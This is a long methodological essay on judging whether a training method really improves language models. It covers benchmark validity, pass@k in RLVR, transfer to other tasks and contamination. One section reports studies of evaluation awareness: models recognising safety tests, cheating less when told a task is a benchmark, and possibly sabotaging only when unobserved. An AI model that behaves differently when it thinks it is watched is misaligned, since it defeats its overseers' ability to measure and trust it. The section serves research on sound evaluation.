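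Such limits belong in the title and abstract as well as in the limitations section, because many readers see only the title and abstract. "M improves reasoning" could become "M improves Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics". When results differ between models, the claim should include each result. On MATH-500, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B by 16.7 points and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 5.7. Reporting both changes is more accurate than reporting their average, a gain of 5.5 points, which describes neither model.

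## Choosing benchmarks that measure the claimed ability

A benchmark score is several steps removed from the ability a paper claims to improve. Researchers choose a task that should require the ability, collect items (individual problems) for it, and apply a metric that turns the model's answers into a number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these steps with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

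Training can raise a benchmark score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. GSM8K requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a method that only improves a model's arithmetic will raise its score. The AIME bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a gain there may not appear on problems with larger numbers. Exact matching counts an answer as correct only if it is written in the expected form, so training with rewards for format alone can raise a mathematics score. A benchmark that ranks existing models sensibly can therefore still mislead about a new training method if the method improves something else that affects the score.

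### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully benchmark developers handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and automatic screening with GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Then 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

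| Step | What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Ability | Used a contested definition (among papers that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Task | Used artificial tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Task | Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Items | Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Metric | Used exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
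| Metric | Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Claim | Gave evidence that the benchmark measures the ability | 53.4% |

These figures describe what the papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its developers never argued that it was. The figures are also approximate. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, as well as exams such as the AIME, which were designed for people rather than language models.

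The review ends with a checklist for benchmark developers:

1. Define the ability, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills that affect the score, including the answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, including reworded versions.
4. Explain the limits of any reused dataset.
5. Test for contamination, and keep some items private.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of each score.
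7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of the ability.

Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are less sure that it measures "logical reasoning", partly because the developers did not measure reading comprehension separately. The developers gave their own model a calculator, which reduces the influence of arithmetic, but the benchmark does not require one. The developers also did no error analysis.

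Error analysis is useful for comparing training methods because it can show what the new method changed. Suppose a model trained with the new method solves 40 problems that the baseline fails. If the baseline set up 30 of them correctly but made arithmetic errors, the evidence supports a claim of improved arithmetic much more strongly than one of improved reasoning.

### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

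A checklist relies on judgement, so Kearns, one of the reviewers, also tried a statistical approach. If two benchmarks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) looked for such patterns in the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The scores covered 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

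Larger models do better at almost everything, which makes unrelated tasks look related. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. The thesis therefore builds size into its statistical model:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(A − β)))

- A is a weighted sum of the model's abilities plus an error specific to the task. Each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters.
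- β is the difficulty of the task, and α is how sharply its score rises with ability.
- c is the score that guessing would give, for example 0.5 with two options.

The abilities are factors, hidden variables that the software infers from the correlations. A conventional linear analysis that ignored size gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. The new model gave three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first mostly affects counting and simple parsing, the second sarcasm and logical deduction, and the third tasks with many steps to track.

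Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for model size. However, a version that used the curve but left out size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so replacing the straight line with a curve was enough to break up the dominant factor.

The new model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The approach is promising, but it is too early to treat its factors as established abilities.

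The correlations are still useful for checking a gain. Scores on two of the tasks, which both involve recalling details from a list of objects, correlated at 0.93. If M raised the score on one by 10 points and left the other unchanged, M probably taught the model something specific to the first task. The reverse inference is weaker, because these correlations come from differences between existing models, and a new training method may not preserve them.

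### "Improved reasoning" at one attempt and at many

RLVR papers often report a gain in pass@1 as an improvement in reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared RL-trained models with their base models, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The main mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and sampling settings before and after training. Further experiments covered programming and problems with images.

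The trained models were ahead at one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128 attempts. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On one part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, though one of those 20 was a problem the base model had missed.

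Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. Scores in the table are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
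| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Stopping training at different points could therefore lead two papers to different conclusions about whether RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

The ranking of training methods also depended on k. After 150 steps, DAPO led GRPO by 26.5% to 25.1% at pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test problems, but GRPO led by 68.3% to 67.0% at pass@256. Differences this small could be due to chance.

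### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. On each attempt, the base model has a 40% chance of solving an easy problem and a 5% chance of solving a hard one. Training raises the chance to 90% for easy problems and lowers it to 0.1% for hard ones.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 45.1% |
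| 4 | 52.8% | 50.2% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 54.8% |

Pass@1 doubles because the trained model solves easy problems much more reliably. With 100 attempts, the base model already solved nearly all the easy problems, so the only large change is that the trained model solves fewer hard ones. The trained model is therefore better for a person who asks each question once, while the base model is better for a program that can automatically test 100 candidate solutions.

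GRPO could cause such a loss. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer and so provide no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems can make the rare correct solution even rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a similar explanation and locates the loss in problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

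### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some later work supports the original finding. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern on two smaller Qwen models, with higher accuracy after RLVR but no improvement at large k.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticizes the metric because many attempts at a problem with a numerical answer give a model many chances to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The paper proposes Cover@τ (tau), the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. In the example above, Cover@50% rises from 0% to 50% with training, while Cover@3% falls from 100% to 50%.

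Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues also found the pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is almost impossible. For AIME, they removed problems that were easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of six problems and the trained model to four of six. These samples are small, but they show that the base model's successes were not all luck.

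Another objection is that a total score can hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that some became solvable within 256 attempts while others stopped being solvable. If a model learns to solve 5 new problems but can no longer solve 8 others, its pass@256 falls.

The strongest counter-examples come from tasks on which the base model never succeeded. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 made 128 attempts at each problem in one family of programming puzzles and solved none of them. After RL in several stages, it solved all of them. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) describes a vision-language model that failed on mazes with two or more turns even with 512 attempts. After RLVR, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes.

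These results rule out the general claim that RLVR can never extend what a model can solve in practice. They don't show that ordinary RLVR on mathematics does so, because both models were trained on narrow families of puzzles. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the task is to what the base model can already do. A gain in pass@1 alone doesn't show whether a model has learned a new ability or become more reliable at an old one.

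### Safety tests that a model may recognise

Safety benchmarks can also fail to measure the claimed improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it recognises a test and in 20% when it does not. If it recognises 10% of tests, the measured rate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20%, or 18.2%. If a new training method raises recognition to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate drops to 5.6%. The model looks much safer, but it still misbehaves in 20% of cases when it does not recognise a test.

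Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they have no direct way to observe it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the UK government's AI Security Institute tested for it in four models from 2025. The models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. To measure unprompted awareness, the institute had another language model search the transcripts for any mention of being tested. To measure prompted awareness, it asked the models to tell test transcripts from real ones, either by comparing two transcripts or by judging the conversation each had just had.

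The real transcripts came from the institute's own use of Claude Code, a programming assistant. The researchers also ran the tasks from those transcripts through their simulation, to separate the effect of an unrealistic setting from that of a suspicious task. On ordinary tasks, the best model picked out the simulated transcript 62% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. All the models tested did considerably better on the sabotage scenarios, often citing the high stakes. The simulated setting was therefore fairly convincing, but the tasks that mattered most for safety still looked like tests.

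A model can also mention tests less often while becoming better at recognising them. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when asked directly, it was slightly better than Sonnet at recognising the sabotage tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports the same divergence in later tests. Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Silence about a test is therefore poor evidence that a model has not recognised it. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they caution that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it.

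Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the internal activations of six open-weight models. They built a probe, a direction in the activations that separates "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At each model's best layer, the probe gave a random test prompt a more test-like score than a random user prompt over 70% of the time. This may partly reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as subject and style.

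At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign in the text that the model was aware of being tested. The correlation between the probe's score and the awareness expressed in the text never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction correlated as strongly. But pushing the activations towards the test-like side made models mention tests more often, so the probe's direction can influence what a model writes even though the probe's score hardly predicts it.

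The share of answers from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 that showed some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after pre-training to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% after reasoning training. The two models in a comparison may therefore differ in awareness even if neither training method was meant to affect it.

Researchers also disagree about what models do when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), of the evaluator Apollo Research, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when awareness of being tested was suppressed and less when it was added. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models sometimes misbehave because they are trying to give researchers an interesting result. If so, recognising a test could make measured behaviour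 worse. The models in that study classed between 15% and 55% of interactions as tests even when the prompt stated that the model was in real use.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured changed their scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong. A model's score may depend more on what it takes the test to measure than on whether it recognises that it is being tested.

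Telling models that a task is part of a benchmark can change how they compare. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, an improvement of 23 points. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%, which doubled the apparent improvement to 46 points. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

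Researchers comparing two safety-training methods can test both models with and without cues that the prompt is a test. If the new method is better only when those cues are present, the result is little evidence of better behaviour in ordinary use. Data from real use is better evidence but harder to obtain, and rare, serious misbehaviour may never appear in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial auditing because each has shortcomings.

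### Matching the metric and the evidence to the claim

Researchers should choose the metric based on the claim, before they see results. Otherwise they can try several values of k and report the one that favours their method.

| Claim about method M | Suitable metric | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right more often on the first attempt | Pass@1 | A similar gain on a second benchmark of the same ability |
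| The model reliably solves more problems | Cover@τ, with τ fixed in advance | The same result at a nearby τ |
| The model solves problems that the base model could not | Pass@k at large k, compared problem by problem | Answers that are hard to guess, or a manual check of the reasoning |
| The model behaves more safely | Rate of misbehaviour, with and without test cues | Similar results in realistic or actual use |

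To show that a training method improves an ability such as "reasoning", researchers need a suitable metric and gains on several benchmarks that require the ability but differ in their items and answer format. The broader the claim, the more subjects the gain should appear in. The gain should shrink only slightly when researchers remove the need for other skills.

For example, suppose training method M raises a model's GSM8K score from 60% to 68%, and the researchers then give both the baseline and the M model a calculator. If the scores become 70% and 71%, most of M's advantage was in arithmetic. If they become 70% and 78%, arithmetic cannot explain the gain, but better reading or a more convenient answer format still could.

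## Testing whether the gain carries over to other tasks

To support a claim about reasoning in general, researchers have to test the model on tasks unlike its training data. The result can depend on which tasks they choose, because the same training often improves a model on some tasks and makes it worse on others.

### Choosing near, middle and far tasks

How far away a task is depends on the training data. For a model trained on competition mathematics, a balanced set of benchmarks could look like this:

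| Distance | Example tasks | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Near | New problems from similar competitions | Whether the model learned more than its training problems |
| Middle | Programming, physics questions | Whether the gain reaches tasks that need similar steps |
| Far | Legal questions, following instructions, refusing harmful requests | Whether the gain is general, and whether training did damage |

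*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough measure of how much types of task differ. One language model solved 1,470 sample problems, and another labelled each step of the solutions, for example as planning or checking. Mathematics and code had the most similar mix of steps, with a divergence of 0.18, where 0 means identical. Knowledge-intensive tasks, such as medicine, law and finance, had a divergence of 0.29 from mathematics and 0.69 from code.

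Mathematics and code are weak choices for far tasks, even for a model trained on neither, because many kinds of training raise scores on them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that a model trained with RL on ordinary chat prompts, using a reward model to grade responses, did nearly as well in both areas as one trained with RLVR on mathematics problems.

An additional benchmark provides less new evidence when its scores closely track those of benchmarks already run. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) uses correlations between benchmarks to pick the few that best predict the rest. Running only those saves money when ranking ordinary models, but a benchmark that closely tracks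 the others is poorly suited to detecting damage that only a new training method causes.

Researchers should choose their benchmarks before training and report results on all of them. They should also keep some out of development, because a method can overfit to the benchmarks that repeatedly guide its design. *Olmo 3* (2025) used 43 tasks to guide pre-training and held back four benchmarks, one for each broad ability it targeted. *Tulu 3* (2024) checked its earlier decisions on unseen benchmarks and found that it had partly overfitted to MATH.

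### Eighteen released models and a controlled experiment

Hu and colleagues first compared 18 publicly released RL-trained models with their base models on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code and five in knowledge-intensive tasks. On average, the RL-trained models gained 2.87 points on benchmarks from their training domains and lost 3.19 points on the others.

Many of the 18 models did not follow this pattern. Eight got worse even in their training domains, and six improved outside them. Two coding models gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in their own domain, and without them the average in-domain change would be −0.2 points. The base models for these two had solved only 0.5% and 5.0% of MBPP, a set of easy programming problems, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer in a usable form.

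Models trained only on mathematics improved by 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in code, while models trained only on code improved by 9.49 points in code and 15.44 in mathematics. Across all models trained on mathematics, code or both, scores on knowledge-intensive tasks fell by an average of 0.27 points. These models also differed in training data, algorithm and settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training domain.

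In the second stage, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO and the same hyper-parameters. Each copy received 40,000 problems of a different type (mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive). Mathematics training improved performance on code more than code training improved performance on mathematics. Knowledge training improved performance on mathematics but lowered the overall score on knowledge-intensive tasks. The table gives the change in points on those tasks.

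| Benchmark | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medicine) | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| TabFact (facts in tables) | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| FinBench (finance) | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains in mathematics and code do not transfer to less structured reasoning. The table supports the claim that there is no general gain, but most of the evidence for a loss comes from finance. Legal reasoning hardly changed under any of the three kinds of training.

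They also repeated the mathematics training with DAPO instead of GRPO, and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the base model. The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains was about 5 points each time. They take this as evidence that weak transfer is inherent to this kind of training. Outside mathematics, the Qwen-based model lost 1.81 points and the Llama model gained 1.41. The gap can therefore be similar whether a model gets worse on other tasks or improves on them by less than it does in mathematics.

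### Why the same training can help one model and hurt another

In June 2025, Cheng, Hao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another domain. They improved much less at logic puzzles, predicting what a program does, and answering questions about tables when they weren't trained on those kinds of problems.

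They suggest that RL easily draws out abilities that pre-training covered heavily. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that gains transfer between tasks with similar reasoning steps. Mathematics and code are common in pre-training data and also resemble each other, so transfer between them fits both explanations.

The difficulty of the training problems also affected whether the gain carried over. Training Qwen2.5-7B mainly on harder mathematics problems, rather than on a mixture, raised its score on the AMC competition by 6.3 points but lowered its score on HumanEval, a set of easy programming problems, by 9.2. Testing only on mathematics would have favored the harder problems and missed the drop in programming.

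Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested each run on 13 tasks every 10 steps and kept the checkpoint with the best average. They therefore chose the model partly by its results on tasks outside the training domain and then scored it on those same tasks, which may make transfer look better than it was.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found that transfer depends on direction. It calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies for 12 pairs of training and test domains, and nine improved on the base model. Mathematics was the most useful domain to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other domains.

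In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT the same RL training on 48,000 mathematics problems. They also fine-tuned both models on worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. The table shows changes in points from the base model on 7 of their 18 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen, RL | Qwen, fine-tuning | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
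| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +18.8 | +48.7 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | +5.9 | −10.6 | +0.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | +13.7 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | +7.5 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | −8.2 | −26.8 | +9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −44.2 | −1.2 |
| WildGuardTest (safety) | −7.7 | −49.5 | −1.2 |

After RL, one model's score rose and the other's fell on 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Either model family or training stage could explain this difference, since only the Gemma model was instruction-tuned. Both models got worse at following instructions and on the two safety benchmarks.

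Which method did better also depended on how far the task was from mathematics. Among the Qwen models, fine-tuning beat RL on all four mathematics benchmarks, but RL beat fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 others. Fine-tuning scored exactly zero on two benchmarks, so some of its losses may be failures to give a readable answer. Even so, testing only mathematics would have led researchers to choose fine-tuning, the weaker method on most of the other benchmarks.

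Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute both transfer and forgetting to a change in which strategies a model tends to use. They propose that RL strengthens strategies that solve the training problems, and that this change spreads to tasks the model treats as similar. The score rises if those tasks need the same strategies and falls if they need others. Across 16 answers per question, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 after. This drop fits the explanation, but the experiment did not test whether it caused the gains and losses on particular tasks.

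### Giving every model the same preparation

Benchmarks often rank models differently, even when they test similar skills. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) argue in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that much of this disagreement arises because developers train their models on different data. A model can do well on one benchmark because its training data included similar tasks.

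To test this, they fine-tuned each of 61 models on the training data for each of 24 benchmarks, then compared the rankings before and after. They tried three learning rates for each combination and kept the best on separate validation problems. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without the extra training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning that both ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. With the extra training, the average τ rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

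After all the models received the same fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variance in their scores, up from 70%. For models that had only been pre-trained, the ranking after fine-tuning also closely matched how well each model had predicted ordinary recent text beforehand. This suggests that fine-tuning revealed existing differences between the models rather than creating them.

Fine-tuning both models on a benchmark's training problems can also help explain a gain from a training method. Suppose a model trained with method M scores 62% on a benchmark and the baseline scores 55%, and researchers then fine-tune both on the same 5,000 training problems. If both reach 70%, M mainly provided preparation that ordinary fine-tuning could also provide. If the model trained with M reaches 76% and the baseline reaches 70%, M improved something that the fine-tuning did not. Even in the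 first case, M is the better choice for someone who will use the model without further training.

Preparing a model for a benchmark can be as simple as teaching it an answer format. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements went from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, a benchmark it was not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the answer format, accounted for 42 of the 52 points, and reinforcement learning added the other 10.

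Zhang and colleagues ranked models ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so their results don't show how reliably the procedure would rank two versions of one model whose scores differ by a few points. Most of their benchmarks are multiple-choice, and they left out six on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve many of the models. The procedure can also hide damage, because a model that has lost the ability to do a task may regain it during the extra training, so researchers also need the scores from before that training.

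### Five factuality methods under one protocol

Papers can each report a gain without giving any basis for comparing their methods. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated five methods for making models state fewer falsehoods. No base model or test set was used in all five original papers, and their metrics treated refusals differently.

They first tried to reproduce each result under its original protocol, but none fully reproduced. FLAME scored 54.2 for factuality on biographies, higher than the published 47.9. But its answers won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, against 51.2% in the original paper, which had claimed no loss of helpfulness. FactAlign's released model improved on its base model, but a retrained version got worse.

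They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and scored the resulting models the same way. The first two columns below give the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last two give precision, the percentage of a model's factual claims that a web search supported.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | Biographies | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
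| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 58.2 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

Four of the five methods beat the untrained model in at least one column, so any of the four could look like an improvement if a paper reported only that column. None of the gains in the table was statistically significant. FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because it wrote roughly one sentence per person, with an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

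The scoring rules often mattered more than the method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web searches, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed.

The published gains did not carry over to the common base model with the training budget used here. This doesn't prove that the methods are useless, because each was trained only once on that model, with LoRA and often a smaller budget than in the original paper. In the original-protocol test, FactGRPO received a tenth of the published training steps.

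### Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results

Selective reporting can create an apparent gain from nothing. Suppose researchers test M and a baseline on ten benchmarks, and M has no true effect on any of them. Each measured difference is independent normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the four largest of ten such differences are 1.54, 1.00, 0.66 and 0.38 standard deviations above zero, so the expected average of the best four is

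2 × (1.54 + 1.00 + 0.66 + 0.38) / 4 ≈ 1.8 points

The expected average over all ten benchmarks is still zero. A reader who believed the researchers had chosen the four benchmarks in advance would calculate a standard error of 2/√4, or 1 point, and see a gain 1.8 standard errors above zero.

Selection is even more misleading when M helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Suppose its true effects average zero across tasks but vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. With noise included, the measured differences have a standard deviation of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points, and the average gain on the best four is about 4.0 points. Repeating the experiment on those four would still give about 3.2 points, because M is better on them. A replication limited to the selected benchmarks can therefore confirm the gain while missing the benchmarks on which M did worse.

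*Over-optimism in benchmark studies*, a 2021 reanalysis of an earlier comparison of prediction methods, found that almost any method could reach almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, the metric, the treatment of missing results and the way of combining scores. The range of ranks was smaller, but still large, when these choices were made one after another, as a researcher looking for a good result might make them.

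Reports on language models often omit benchmark scores, but an omission doesn't prove cherry-picking. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' published scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and found results for only 10.3% of the possible combinations. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers may leave out a benchmark because the best models already score near its maximum, because it is expensive, or for strategic reasons.

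*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for strategic reporting by comparing models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading laboratories had reported with their estimated abilities on benchmarks the laboratories had not reported. The difference was small and not statistically significant. This is some evidence against widespread distortion by large developers, but it is weak evidence about papers on training methods, where researchers may choose benchmarks that favour one method.

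### What an average hides

Reporting the average over every benchmark prevents cherry-picking, but the result still depends on how much each benchmark counts. Hu and colleagues weight benchmarks by the number of answers, which gives the coding model Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B an average loss of 23.3 points outside its training domain. The model improved on six of the nine benchmarks there, rising from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K, but LegalBench, where it fell from 61.7% to 17.5%, dominates the weighted average. Weighting the nine benchmarks equally gives an average gain of 14.1 points.

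Equal weights also cause a problem, because they count similar benchmarks several times. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to their collection, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in an equally weighted ranking, and by 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight.

One benchmark can also account for much of an average gain. RL raised Gemma's average score on the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics by 0.9 points, but without CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the average change was −1.1 points. In the study by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on all six domains beat the mathematics-focused Open-Reasoner-Zero by an average of 6.7 points across 17 benchmarks, though it was behind on both mathematics benchmarks. One kind of logic puzzle supplied 2.6 of those points, but only the first model had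 trained on it, so it was a far task only for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

Researchers can show these differences by reporting every score, separate averages for near, middle and far tasks, and the largest decline. They can also recalculate each average leaving out one benchmark at a time. If removing a single benchmark changes which method scores highest, they should name that benchmark in their claim.

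## Checking whether the base model has already seen the test

Contamination can distort a comparison even when both methods start from the same base model. It cancels out only if both methods draw equally on what the model memorised, and a training method can change exactly that. Let m_M be the points that memorised answers add to the score after training with M, and m_B the points they add after training with the baseline. Then

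measured gain = real gain + (m_M − m_B)

Suppose models trained with M and GRPO would both score 50% on a test the base model had never seen. If memorised answers add 12 points to the M model's score and 5 to the GRPO model's, M leads by 62% to 55% without being any better at new problems. If memorised answers add more to the GRPO model's score instead, they can hide a real advantage of M.

### How training changes the use of memorised answers

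In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) contaminated models on purpose. They continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens, once with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test problems included near the start and once without. By the end, the contaminated and clean models scored about the same. They then trained both on clean problems, after which the contaminated models scored higher than the clean ones, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4.

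The lead was usually larger after supervised fine-tuning than after GRPO, so comparing the two methods on a contaminated model would have slightly favoured fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the lead appeared only on the leaked benchmarks, but after GRPO a smaller lead also appeared on related benchmarks that had not leaked. This suggests that GRPO helped the model generalise from some of the leaked material.

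Each of these gaps is small compared with its uncertainty, so the agreement across models is better evidence than any single gap. For two models scoring about 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the formula in the paper gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points on the difference, not counting variation between training runs.

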